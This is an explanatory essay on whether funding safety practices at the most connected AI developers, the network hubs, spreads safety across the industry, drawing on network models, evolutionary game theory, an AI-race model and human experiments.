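# Concentrating AI safety practice in the most connected developers and deployers

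## What would it mean to concentrate safety practice in network hubs?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is usually the work of many organisations. Chip makers sell processors to cloud companies, which rent out computing power to the laboratories that train large models, and thousands of other firms build products on those models. A supplier is upstream of the organisations it supplies, and they are downstream of it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used news articles, press releases and company blogs to map these relationships among 3,677 companies. The best-connected tenth of the companies hold about 80% of the recorded relationships. The search began from 36 large model providers, so the count leans towards those firms and their partners.

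A safety practice is a costly measure that lowers the risk from an AI system, such as testing before release, safeguards against misuse, or monitoring of what people do with it. Because money and expert staff are limited, one proposal is to concentrate them on the few companies that supply, fund, host or compete with hundreds of others, in the hope that the benefits will spread to the rest. The alternative is to ask every organisation to do a little. Both approaches aim to improve collective safety, which is measured by the risk to society that remains from all developers and deployers (the organisations that put AI systems to use) together.

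### Three ways to spend the same effort

Suppose a funder can pay for ten companies out of a thousand to adopt a full safety practice, such as a month of testing before each release. It could choose the ten with the most links to others, choose ten at random, or spread the effort uniformly so that every company gets a hundredth of a testing programme.

The comparison needs the lottery because moving from a uniform spread to the ten best-connected companies changes both where the effort goes and how much each recipient gets. If concentrating on the best-connected ten works better, the reason might be that a whole testing programme catches faults while a hundredth of one catches nothing, in which case any ten companies would have done as well. We can conclude that position in the network matters only if choosing the best-connected ten also works better than choosing ten by lot.

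"The same effort" is also ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models a race between AI developers and measures effort by the number of players made safe, so the best-connected player counts the same as a player with two links. Making each of them safe could cost very different amounts of money. Even in the model, a safe player pays the cost of safety once for every rival it faces, so a player with 50 rivals pays it 50 times. The paper measures success by the share of players who develop unsafely, which gives a small firm the same weight as the largest laboratory, although collective safety depends on how much harm each could do.

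### Nodes, links and hubs

In a network, each actor is a node and each relationship between two actors is a link. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a hub is a node whose degree is far above the average. The cutoff is a matter of choice, and Cimpeanu and colleagues set it at a third of the highest degree in the network. Some links have a direction, as when one firm sells chips to another, while others, such as competition, run both ways.

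In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, Barabási and Albert examined data on film actors who had appeared together, web pages, a power grid and scientific citations. They found that the share of nodes with k links fell roughly as k^(−γ), a power law, with γ between 2.1 and 4. A network with this pattern is called scale-free. At γ = 3, nodes with 20 links are one-eighth as common as nodes with 10, a slow enough decline to leave a few nodes with hundreds of links. If links formed purely at random, most nodes would have close to the average number of links, and there would be almost no hubs.

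Barabási and Albert also proposed a rule that produces one. The network grows by one node at a time, and each newcomer links to existing node i with probability

Π(i) = k_i / Σ_j k_j

that is, in proportion to the links i already has. With three incumbents that have 6, 3 and 1 links, a newcomer making a single link picks them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The largest node therefore tends to gain links fastest, and its lead over the other two widens as the network grows. (The usual names for this are preferential attachment and "the rich get richer".) Under the rule a node's degree grows with the square root of the network's age divided by the node's own time of arrival, so a node that joined at step 10 ends up with about ten times the links of one that joined at step 1,000. Hubs in this model are simply the early arrivals. Nothing in the rule makes them more careful or more competent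 than anyone else.

Barabási and Albert checked that both parts of the rule were necessary. The hubs disappeared when they kept the growth but let new nodes link to any existing node with equal probability. When they kept the preference but stopped adding nodes, every node eventually had a link to every other.

Newcomers can favour popular nodes without knowing which ones are popular. In *Local network growth*, Vazquez (2026) argues that this preference emerges from purely local behaviour, in which a newcomer chooses a node at random and then links to one of its neighbours. A start-up follows such a rule when it asks some other firm which cloud provider it uses and signs up with the same one. A provider with 200 customers is more likely to be chosen this way than a provider with fewer, because 200 firms might name it.

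Clustering is the extent to which a node's neighbours are linked to one another. A firm with four partners has six possible pairs among them, so if three of those pairs work together, its clustering is one half. Barabási and Albert's growth rule produces almost no clustering in a large network. Another rule, in which each new node links to both ends of an existing link, forming a triangle, produces substantial clustering with a similar spread of degrees. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) also notes that networks grown by preferential attachment differ significantly from random networks with the same power law. Finding hubs in the AI industry would therefore not be enough to show which model network it resembles.

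### Four routes from one company's care to everyone else's

The simplest way a hub's safety practice can matter is through coverage. If much of the world's AI use runs through one company's servers, monitoring on those servers covers that use without anyone else having to change anything. Coverage depends on the volume of use, so a company with three enormous customers can cover more than a company with two hundred small ones.

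Copying depends on other companies' choices. A rival might notice that the hub tests its models for a month and still makes money, and decide to do the same. If the hub loses sales because of the testing, the rival may decide against it.

Through inheritance, a customer that builds on a model takes on its safeguards and faults along with its abilities. Cen and colleagues use the word "descendants" for all the organisations that buy from a supplier, directly or through others, and point out that the supplier's behaviour affects every one of them. In their data, OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, and ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. If OpenAI trains a model to refuse certain requests, the refusals could turn up two steps away in a ByteDance product. Inheritance can also reach machines the supplier never sees, which coverage cannot,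 because a model's properties go with it.

Gatekeepers, companies that control something scarce, can also set terms of access by making their customers' conduct a condition of sale. For example, a gatekeeper could refuse to sell computing power to developers that do no testing. This power could serve safety, but Cen and colleagues mention it mainly as a worry, because the few actors who hold it can also keep newcomers out.

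To distinguish the routes, suppose an AI model supplier has 20 customers of equal size, each of which buys only from that supplier and has no other links. Either the supplier or one customer adopts a safety practice.

| Route | The supplier adopts | One customer adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The use of all 20 products, if it runs through the supplier's servers | One twentieth of that use |
| Copying | 20 companies have an example to copy | One company, the supplier, has an example to copy |
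| Inheritance | 20 products, and anything that others build on them | One product, and anything that others build on it |
| Terms of access | 20 companies must comply or leave | The supplier must comply or lose a twentieth of its sales |

The supplier comes out ahead in every row, but each entry is an upper limit. Customers may run the model on their own machines, where the supplier can't monitor it, or retrain it until the refusals disappear. They may also respond to new terms by moving to a supplier that has none, which is called displacement. The rows can't be added together, because they count the same 20 customers four times, and a contract that requires a filter adds very little if the model already has one.

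### The prisoner's dilemma and the imitation rule

Coverage, inheritance and terms of access depend mostly on engineering and contracts, while copying depends on what companies choose to do when they watch one another. The network models of copying use two standard tools.

One is the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers each decide whether to pay for safety testing or skimp on it. If both pay, each gets 3 points. If neither pays, each gets 1. If only one pays, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each developer does better by skimping whatever the other does, because it gets 5 rather than 3 if the other pays and 1 rather than 0 if the other skimps. So both skimp and get 1, when they could have had 3. In the game's terms, paying is cooperation and skimping is defection. The numbers come from computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, which Szabó and Fáth review in *Evolutionary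 games on graphs*.

The prisoner's dilemma is a loose model of AI safety. Defection hurts only the other player, whereas much of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on people outside the race. But the game does capture the part of the problem that matters for copying, which is that a firm loses by being careful and its careless rival gains from it.

The other tool is a rule for imitation. Players in these models do not reason about strategy. Each plays the game with all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Every so often one player, A, looks at a randomly chosen neighbour, B, and copies B's behaviour with probability

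p = 1 / (1 + exp(β(f_A − f_B)))

where f_A and f_B are the two players' payoffs and β is the strength of selection, meaning how much payoffs influence the choice. With β = 1, a player on 3 points copies a neighbour on 5 points with probability 0.88. A player on 5 copies a neighbour on 3 with probability 0.12, so mistakes happen. Equal payoffs make it a coin toss, and at β = 0 it is always a coin toss. Since payoffs are sums over all of a player's links, a hub can easily be ten points ahead of a neighbour with two links, and at β = 1 a ten-point lead makes copying all but certain.

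Suppose the supplier and its 20 customers follow this rule, and each company gets one turn to look at a neighbour. If the supplier has adopted the practice, all 20 customers see its example, because they have no other neighbour. If one customer has adopted it, the supplier sees that example one time in 20 on average, because it chooses among 20 customers. The supplier's example is therefore seen 400 times as often, before accounting for payoffs. But this ratio assumes that companies can imitate each other across every link. Cimpeanu and colleagues make that assumption by letting players copy exactly those they compete with, so their links represent rivalry. Supply links are different. A hospital software firm that buys access to a model has no model of its own to test, and the companies most likely to copy a laboratory are other laboratories. The links that matter for copying are therefore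 those between rivals, and a company with hundreds of customers may have only a handful of them.

Suppose there is no network structure, so everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, and let ρ be the share of players who cooperate. With the payoffs above, a cooperator earns 3ρ per game on average and a defector earns 5ρ + (1 − ρ). The difference is 1 + ρ, so defectors always earn more. Szabó and Fáth show that imitation then drives cooperation to zero. Cooperation cannot return after that, because there are no cooperators left to copy. To study an intervention, some modellers therefore add committed safe players, called "zealots" in the papers, who always choose safety and never copy others.

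Hubs affect whether a population cooperates, at least in simulations. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, found that cooperation survived stronger temptations to defect as the number of links per player became more uneven. According to Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, cooperators and defectors tend to coexist when links are even, while uneven links turn the dilemma into a coordination problem for the whole population. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, report that such coordination usually ends with everyone behaving alike. That could mean everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, which is why fixing the behaviour of a few hubs in advance seems so attractive.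 Cimpeanu and colleagues apply the idea to AI and argue that interventions on a small, well-connected minority of developers could move a whole population towards safety.

In all of these models, a hub's behaviour spreads only by copying. Players don't build on each other's products and can't refuse to supply each other. If copying is weak among real AI companies, the models are much less relevant to them, but a hub could still matter through coverage, inheritance or terms of access.

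## Why do hubs help cooperation spread in some models and not in others?

Most of the evidence that hubs favour cooperation comes from simulations of a simplified prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns b points and the cooperator earns nothing. Modellers call b the temptation to defect and usually try values between 1 and 2. At b = 1.5, defecting against a cooperator earns 50% more than cooperating with one.

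### Cooperation levels with and without hubs

Santos and Pacheco (2005), in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*, put players on networks that grow by Barabási and Albert's rule. Players copied a neighbour only if it had earned more than they had, which is a stricter rule than the formula given earlier. Cooperation dominated across the whole range of temptations. The same happened in the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which a player does better to cooperate if the other defects. The results held in populations as small as about 100, which matters for AI because few companies train large models.

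Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, give some levels for the same game and copying rule with 10,000 players. On a Barabási–Albert network, everyone cooperated up to a temptation of about 1.4. At b = 2, with eight links per player on average, about 40% still did. On a square grid, where every player has four neighbours and there are no hubs, Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators die out once b passes about 1.1, even at the most favourable level of random error. (The grid result uses a slightly different copying rule.)

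Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts found that, between these extremes, cooperation rises as links become more unevenly distributed, but Pinheiro and Hartmann later got the best outcomes at intermediate levels of unevenness.

*Social diversity promotes the emergence of cooperation in public goods games* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2008) studies a group dilemma. A player with k neighbours takes part in k + 1 groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. Cooperators put 1 point into the pot of each group they belong to. The pot is multiplied by r, and all members share it equally, including those who put in nothing. In a group of five with r = 3, each point returns only 0.6 to its contributor, although the group gains 2. Cooperation took hold at a lower r on scale-free networks than on regular ones.

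Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) repeated that set-up in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, with 1,000 players and four links each on average. Cooperators survived on the scale-free network from r = 3 upwards, as in the 2008 paper. But the gap between that network and a ring without hubs tended to disappear when the simulations ran for longer, so at least some of the hubs' apparent advantage in this game was that cooperation spread faster.

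### How a cooperating hub beats a defecting one

Szabó and Fáth explain the mechanism with two linked hubs. Hub X cooperates and hub Y defects. Each has 49 other neighbours who play with nobody else, and half of these cooperate at the start. The temptation payoff is 1.5.

At first Y earns more than X. It gets 1.5 points from each cooperator it meets, including X, for a total of about 38, while X gets 1 point from each of its cooperating neighbours, about 24.5 in all. Both hubs earn far more than the small players around them, who play only one game each and can earn at most 1.5 points, so the small players copy their own hub. X's neighbours become cooperators, and its income rises towards 49. Y's neighbours become defectors, which leaves Y with nobody to exploit except X, and its income falls towards 1.5. X now earns more than Y, so when Y compares itself with X, it is very likely to copy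 X.

The order of events depends on how often players look at each other. A small player can look only at its hub, so it can change within a turn or two. A hub choosing at random among 50 neighbours looks at the other hub, on average, once in 50 turns. By the time the hubs compare incomes, Y's early lead has usually gone.

Li and colleagues studied a similar case where every small player starts as a cooperator. If the cooperating hub happens to look at the defecting hub in the first round, it has about a one in three chance of switching to defection. That chance drops to zero once the defecting hub has 33 or fewer cooperating neighbours left. In the average of 1,000 simulations with 50 neighbours per hub, cooperation around the defecting hub fell almost to nothing, then the hub switched to cooperation and its neighbours followed.

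Y's conversion is fragile. Just after Y starts to cooperate, it earns 1 point from X, while each of its 49 defecting neighbours earns 1.5 from Y, so they have no reason to copy it. But in both simulations, small players have a 10% chance of copying each other at random, which represents influence from the rest of the network and keeps a few cooperators near Y. With just one of these cooperators, Y earns 2 points, more than its defecting neighbours get. Szabó and Fáth add that the mechanism needs hubs with many neighbours and fails if the random copying is too strong.

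The process favours cooperating hubs because every hub's payoff comes from cooperating neighbours. A defecting hub destroys its own payoff by turning its neighbours into defectors, while a cooperating hub creates more of the cooperators it depends on.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Topological Conditions of Scale-free Networks for Cooperation to Evolve*, simulated 10,000 players on an Apollonian network, which starts as a triangle and grows by placing each new node inside an existing triangle and linking it to the three corners. Only the three or four best-connected players cooperated at the start, yet cooperation could spread to everyone as long as b was below 2. These hubs followed the same copying rule as everyone else and could switch to defection, but the rule made them slow to switch. The chance of copying a better-scoring neighbour is the gap in points divided by b times the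 larger of the two players' link counts. At b = 1.5, a hub with 1,000 links that is ten points behind a small neighbour copies it less than 1% of the time.

Hubs can also reduce cooperation. In a model Szabó and Fáth describe, switching one influential player from cooperation to defection caused large drops in cooperation throughout the population.

### Whom the hubs have links with

The two-hub example depends on the link between X and Y, because Y has to see that X is doing better. Simulations support this. Szabó and Fáth report that cooperation collapsed when modellers removed the links between hubs from scale-free networks. Santos and Pacheco also found less cooperation when they weakened or removed the correlations that growth creates between players.

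Li and colleagues studied this by comparing the Barabási–Albert network with one that has the same degree distribution. In the second network, only a few recently added nodes can gain links at any time, so it grows into a long chain of tight clusters. The shortest path between two players with at least 50 links runs through more than 100 others on average, compared with slightly more than one on the Barabási–Albert network. At b = 2 and eight links per player, cooperation was zero on the chain-like network, compared with the 40% mentioned above for the Barabási–Albert network.

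A single go-between is enough to protect a defecting hub. Suppose X cooperates and Y, the hub, defects. They have no direct link but share a neighbour, Z, and Y's other neighbours have all become defectors. If Z defects, it sees X's high income and may copy X. Once Z cooperates, it earns 1 point from X and nothing from Y, while Y earns 1.5 from Z. Because Y now earns more than Z, Z may copy Y and go back to defecting. Z can keep switching for ever. Y keeps defecting because it never sees X, and the only cooperator it sees, Z, earns less than it does.

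Too many links between hubs can hurt cooperation. In *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021) took networks of 1,024 players and repeatedly swapped the ends of pairs of links, so that every player kept the same number of links but had different partners. Cooperation was high only in a narrow range of these arrangements, fairly close to the extreme where hubs link mostly to players with few links. When hubs linked mostly to one another, most of them defected.

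One likely reason is that hubs linked mainly to each other have little contact with other players. Yang and colleagues found that cooperation spreads well when every player, except the best-connected one, has at least one neighbour with more links than itself. Cooperation can then pass down from the largest hub to the smallest player. Random rewiring breaks these paths and leaves many small players with no larger neighbour to copy, and defectors can survive around them. Restoring the paths raised cooperation a great deal, but preserving only the links among the four largest hubs did not.

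Large AI laboratories compete directly and surely watch one another, so the hubs are probably connected. It is less clear whether a small developer also watches the large ones or only other small developers. If it watches only its peers, it may be one of those local leaders.

### What players compare

The two-hub example also depends on players comparing total points. Suppose instead that they compare points per link. Even if all its neighbours cooperate, X averages only 1 point per link, while a defector whose only link is to X averages 1.5. X's neighbours would then have no reason to copy X, and X might well copy them. Szabó and Fáth report simulations in which dividing payoffs by the number of links removed most of the gain in cooperation. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* similarly finds that results on Barabási–Albert networks depend strongly on the rules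 by which the game proceeds.

For companies, the difference is roughly that between total profit and profit per customer. The first kind of model describes a start-up that admires a laboratory for its size, and the second describes one that compares how much businesses earn from each customer.

The scoring also helps cooperating hubs because a cooperator who meets a defector earns nothing but loses nothing. If it lost a point each time, then at the start of the two-hub example X would gain about 24.5 points from its cooperating neighbours and lose about 25.5 to the defectors, ending up at −1. Its defecting neighbours would still have 1.5 each. Having many games would give X no advantage, because it could lose points in each one.

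In line with this arithmetic, *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* finds that uneven networks promote cooperation when taking part in a game costs little, but that higher costs remove the advantage. A fee of half a point per game would take 25 points from X, slightly more than it earns at the start. This is a serious issue for AI because safety testing costs money whether or not rivals do any, and a model of an AI race has to put a figure on that cost.

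It also matters whether cooperators with more links spend more in total. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) studies games in which the benefits may be proportional to what players spend. If every cooperator has 1 point to divide among its neighbours, a hub with 50 neighbours spends 0.02 on each and a player with two spends 0.5 on each. The two players on a link then face different games, which tends to help cooperation. A testing programme that a company pays for once per model seems closer to this fixed total than to a charge for every rival.

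Changing how players compare points can even make cooperation less common on networks with hubs than on networks without them. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014) had each player compare the average points of the cooperators around it, itself included, with the average points of the defectors, and join the group with the higher average. Points accumulated over several rounds before resetting. At a temptation of b = 1.9, and when points accumulated over enough rounds, cooperation was close to zero on scale-free networks but fairly high on random ones. This reversal held for temptations between about 1.6 and 2, while at 1.5 the scale-free networks did well again. Cooperators in this model were spread evenly over players with many and few links instead of gathering on the hubs.

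Players may also care about what most of their neighbours do. Manfredi and colleagues added this kind of conformity to the public goods game. When player i looks at neighbour j, the probability that i copies j is

p = α × (payoff term) + (1 − α) × (share of i's neighbourhood that behaves like j)

The payoff term is zero if j earned less than i and otherwise rises with the gap. The weight α is between 0 and 1 and varies by player. The neighbourhood includes i itself.

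A cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, 30 of whom defect, would ignore a poor defector if it copied only richer players. With α = 0.5, it copies that defector with a probability of about 0.29, because 30 of the 51 players in its neighbourhood (the hub included) defect, and so it can end up following the small players around it.

When the weights varied evenly between 0 and 1, conformity considerably reduced cooperation on the scale-free network at r = 3, and cooperation returned to its level without conformity only at r = 5. Every run ended with either everyone or no one contributing. When most players cared mainly about conformity, about half the runs ended in full cooperation for any r from 3 upwards, so making cooperation more rewarding barely helped. On the ring without hubs, conformity raised cooperation because isolated defectors conformed to the cooperators around them.

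The harm depends on hubs conforming as much as everyone else. Manfredi and colleagues cite earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma in which the harm could be offset if players with more links conformed less. Large AI laboratories may also conform less, since they have little reason to imitate the average start-up, but they could still conform to one another.

### Experiments with people

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,229 Spanish high-school students. They put 625 students on a square grid with four neighbours each and 604 on a network with hubs, where students had 2 to 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 10. All other payoffs were zero. The temptation to defect was therefore 10/7, or about 1.43, a value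 at which simulations predict a high level of cooperation.

Cooperation followed nearly the same path on both networks. It started at around 60%, fell quickly to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30% over 51 rounds. Students with many links appeared no more or less cooperative than the others, though there were few hubs to judge from.

The students did not seem to copy whoever earned most, since their neighbours' actions predicted what they did next and differences in payoff did not. Many were what the researchers call moody conditional cooperators. After cooperating in one round, they were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated too. After defecting, they showed a weak or even reversed response. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted the outcome from a model that included such players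 alongside steady cooperators and defectors. Cooperation in that model was the same on very different networks. A later analysis of the students' choices, *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), describes them as a balance between self-interest and following the local norm, which is close to what Manfredi and colleagues assume.

A weakness of the experiment as a test of hubs is that the screen showed payoffs per link, to stop students guessing how many links their neighbours had. Students therefore couldn't see when a hub had earned more in total, and the simulations had already suggested that hubs lose most of their advantage when players compare payoffs per link. The experiment shows that a network with hubs is not enough to raise cooperation, but it provides much less evidence about what people would do if they could see a hub's total earnings.

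Rand, Nowak and colleagues did show players their neighbours' total earnings in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). They arranged players in rings where everyone had two, four or six neighbours, so there were no hubs. In each round, a player could spend 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, depending on the version of the game. Theory predicted that cooperation would last only if the points each neighbour received, divided by the 10 points spent per neighbour, exceeded the number of neighbours.

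For example, the condition holds with two neighbours and a benefit of 60, where the ratio is 6. A cooperator gives up 20 points, and a single cooperating neighbour returns 60. With six neighbours and the same benefit, the condition fails because a cooperator gives up 60 points and a single cooperating neighbour returns only 60.

In a laboratory experiment at Yale University, 109 students played with two neighbours each and a ratio of 6. Cooperation remained high for 50 rounds when players kept their positions, but declined when the experimenters shuffled them after every round. A larger online experiment with 1,163 people tested all nine combinations of neighbour number and benefit size over 15 rounds. Cooperation levelled off in the three combinations that met the condition and kept falling in the other six. Where the condition held, cooperators formed clusters, and a cooperator surrounded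 by other cooperators switched to defection only 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% where it did not hold.

The condition alone can't explain why the Spanish students behaved differently. Rand and colleagues calculate that the Spanish payoffs were equivalent to a ratio of 5.67, which is higher than both the four neighbours each player had on the grid and the average of 3.13 they give for the network with hubs. They note that the Spanish team ran each network only once, and suggest that high-school students may have experimented more with their choices.

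Showing payoffs per link could have hidden the hubs' success, but it cannot be the reason cooperation fell on the grid. Everyone there had four links, so dividing by the number of links left the ranking of players unchanged.

How people change their minds is a better explanation. If they respond to what their neighbours do rather than what their neighbours earn, cooperating hubs lose the feedback that favours them. A defecting hub with 16 neighbours sets an example to all 16 just as effectively as a cooperating one, even when it loses income. Other experiments also give little support to the idea that cooperation spreads by example. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, players kept the same neighbours throughout, and cooperation did not spread from one to the next.

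Rand and colleagues' result is compatible with this kind of behaviour. They suggest that people who see each other's payoffs may attend more to them, as the simulated players do. But they also note that people might keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it. When the condition holds, one cooperating neighbour is enough to prevent a loss, so clusters of cooperators could survive without anyone copying the most successful player, and hubs would have no special role.

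Neither experiment let players see a hub's total earnings, so neither directly tested the mechanism in the simulations. Companies might resemble the simulated players more than students do, since a rival's revenue is often easier to observe than its testing practices. That would help a careful, visibly profitable hub spread its practices, but it would help a careless one just as much until its income fell.

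All of these games also fixed the players' partners or shuffled them at random. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) let people choose their partners. When players could change their links often, they dropped defectors and linked to cooperators, and cooperation stayed high. Defectors had a reason to start cooperating even if they never imitated anyone, because they lost partners when they defected.

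## What do hubs do in a model of an AI development race?

Unlike the games in the last section, a technology race has a finish line, and a developer that skips safety work may reach it first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled such a race in *To regulate or not*, with all developers competing with one another. Cimpeanu and colleagues put the same game on networks with hubs and then made some of the hubs always follow safe practices.

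### The rules of the race

Two developers race to complete W development steps. A safe developer takes precautions in every round, at a cost c, and completes one step per round. An unsafe developer never takes precautions, so it avoids this cost and completes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1.

In each round the two share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together.

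Unsafe development carries two risks. In each round, there is a probability p_fo that customers find out and refuse the product, so the developer earns nothing and a rival that has not been caught takes the whole market. There is also a probability p_r that a setback wipes out everything the developer has earned in the race.

Cimpeanu and colleagues used these values when they tested committed safe players:

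| Symbol | Meaning | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Steps needed to win | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| B | Prize for winning | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| b | Value of the market in each round | 4 | 4 |
| c | Cost of safety in each round | 1 | 1 |
| s | Speed of an unsafe developer | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| p_fo | Chance of being found out in a round | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| p_r | Chance of losing everything | 0.5 or 0.1 | 0.3 or 0.1 |
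| β | Strength of selection in the imitation rule | 1 | 1 |

A developer's average payoff per round depends on its own strategy and its rival's:

- Safe against safe: B/(2W) + b/2 − c
- Safe against unsafe: (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c
- Unsafe against safe: (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1)]
- Unsafe against unsafe: (1 − p_r) × [sB/(2W) + (1 − p_fo²) × b/2]

B is multiplied by s because an unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds, which makes the same prize worth more per round. In the short race with p_r = 0.5, two safe developers each get 50 from the prize and 2 from the market, minus 1 for safety, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 150 from the prize and 1.2 from the market, and keeps half of that on average.

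| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 51 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 75.6 | 38.25 |

These payoffs make the short race a prisoner's dilemma.

### When private and collective interests differ

In the short race the prize is so large that the market hardly matters. Two unsafe developers collect it s times as fast as two safe ones, but lose it with probability p_r. Han and colleagues show that everyone does better if all are safe when

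p_r > 1 − 1/s

which is one third at s = 1.5. But when everyone competes with everyone, copying favours safety only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

or about 0.78. The second condition is stricter because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

Between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would be better off if all of them were safe, but copying makes them unsafe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, copying leads to safety without any intervention. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and also earns developers more as a group.

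In the long race, the prize is worth only 0.01 points per round to a safe winner, so market earnings determine the outcome. With p_fo = 0.6, developers as a group earn more by being safe once p_r exceeds about 0.22. The 2022 paper prints this inequality the wrong way round. At p_r = 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 1.16 each and two safe ones about 1.01. Yet a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one against either kind of rival, mainly because customers so often catch the unsafe one. This reverses the dilemma, and copying produces more safety than the developers' joint earnings would justify.

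"Better off" here refers to the developers' own average earnings. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback hits other participants in the race, and the boundaries in the short race did not change. But neither paper quantifies harm to the public, and that omission matters a great deal for the innovation zone. In the short race at p_r = 0.1, two unsafe developers earn about 69 each, compared with 51 if both develop safely. If each did more than 18 points of damage per round to people outside the race, society would be better off with safe development even in the innovation zone.

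### A worked example of a safe hub

On a network, each player runs a separate race against every neighbour, adds up the payoffs and uses the imitation rule from the first section. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated 1,000 players with an average of four links each and random starting strategies. They used ten networks of each type and ran every setting 25 times on each network.

Complete networks and square grids gave almost the same results as Han and colleagues' calculations. Networks with hubs had less unsafe development in almost all settings, especially when they were also highly clustered. In the dilemma zone, these networks reduced unsafe development but did not eliminate it.

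Suppose a safe hub has 30 links in the short race, 10 of them to safe players. It earns

10 × 51 + 20 × 1.8 = 546

One of its unsafe neighbours has two links, one to the hub and one to another unsafe player. It earns

75.6 + 38.25 = 113.85

If this neighbour looks at the hub, it is practically certain to copy the hub, which earned more only because it ran 30 races. When payoffs are divided by the number of links, the hub earns 18.2 and the neighbour 56.9, so the neighbour has no reason to switch. In the simulations, dividing payoffs this way made the networks with hubs behave much like those without them.

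The neighbour may not stay safe after copying the hub. It then earns 51 from the hub and 1.8 from its other partner, which is unsafe, for a total of 52.8. If that partner has a second contact who is also unsafe, the partner earns 113.85, and the neighbour will almost certainly copy it when comparing their payoffs. Clustering could help, because a partner that is also linked to the hub can copy the hub too. If both become safe and neither has other links, they have no unsafe player left to imitate.

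An unsafe hub with the same neighbours would earn 10 × 75.6 + 20 × 38.25 = 1,521, nearly three times as much as the safe one, and its neighbours would copy it just as readily. In the previous section, a defecting hub destroyed its own payoff by turning its neighbours into defectors. Here it loses much less, still earning 1,147.5 with 30 unsafe neighbours, because two unsafe developers can share a prize.

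A safe hub with 30 links therefore gets a higher payoff than this unsafe hub only when at least 23 of its neighbours are safe. If p_r rises to 0.65, the payoff from unsafe development falls and 16 safe neighbours are enough. This fits the simulations, where hubs led the move to safety at p_r = 0.65 and 0.78, but having hubs did not improve the outcome at the low end of the dilemma zone.

### Making the best-connected players safe

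Cimpeanu and colleagues then made players permanently safe one after another, starting with the best connected and continuing through the top 10%. In the short race at p_r = 0.5, unsafe development fell sharply as they converted the hubs, fell less as they converted the next best-connected players, and soon levelled off. The effect was larger on networks with high clustering.

They also converted the same 100 players in reverse order, leaving the largest hubs until last. Safety did not rise as steeply. Both sequences end with the same players converted, so the difference must come from who was converted early. This is evidence that the largest hubs have more influence than the players just below them.

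Every player in both sequences came from the best-connected tenth, so the result doesn't show that hubs have more effect than randomly chosen players. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports placing committed players at random on a network with hubs. The supplement does report converting 10% of a population in which everyone competes with everyone, with very little effect on the rest. But all players there have the same number of links, so that test can't separate the effect of players' position from the effect of how many are converted.

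Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, placed committed cooperators at random on Barabási–Albert networks of 1,000 players. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among the others rose markedly only when more than about 25% of players were committed. This result isn't directly comparable with the much smaller numbers in the AI race model, because the two studies use different payoffs and everyone else in Cardillo and Masuda's simulations started as a defector, whereas the AI race model started with a random mix.

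A closer comparison is *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma*, which started cooperators on hubs, on random players or on players with few links. Cooperation was most robust, and spread faster, when they started on hubs. This result supports the idea but doesn't test it for AI, because these cooperators could still switch to defection and the game didn't include a race.

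In a less encouraging experiment in the supplement, the researchers committed a random tenth of the hubs to safety and then gave them outside help. One version added 200 points to each committed hub's payoff, as if it had sped up, and another added 10 million, so that any player looking at a committed hub would copy it. Both produced only slight improvements, and the researchers conclude that targeting such a small minority does not fully resolve the problem.

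That result is surprising if the only obstacle is that safe hubs look unsuccessful. One explanation is the switching in the worked example. A hub's neighbours also look at other players, however rich the hub is. A newly safe player that trades with unsafe ones earns little, so it may switch back.

### One safe player in the long race

In the paper's long race, a single committed safe player, 0.1% of the population, was enough to make everyone safe in most runs if it occupied the largest hub.

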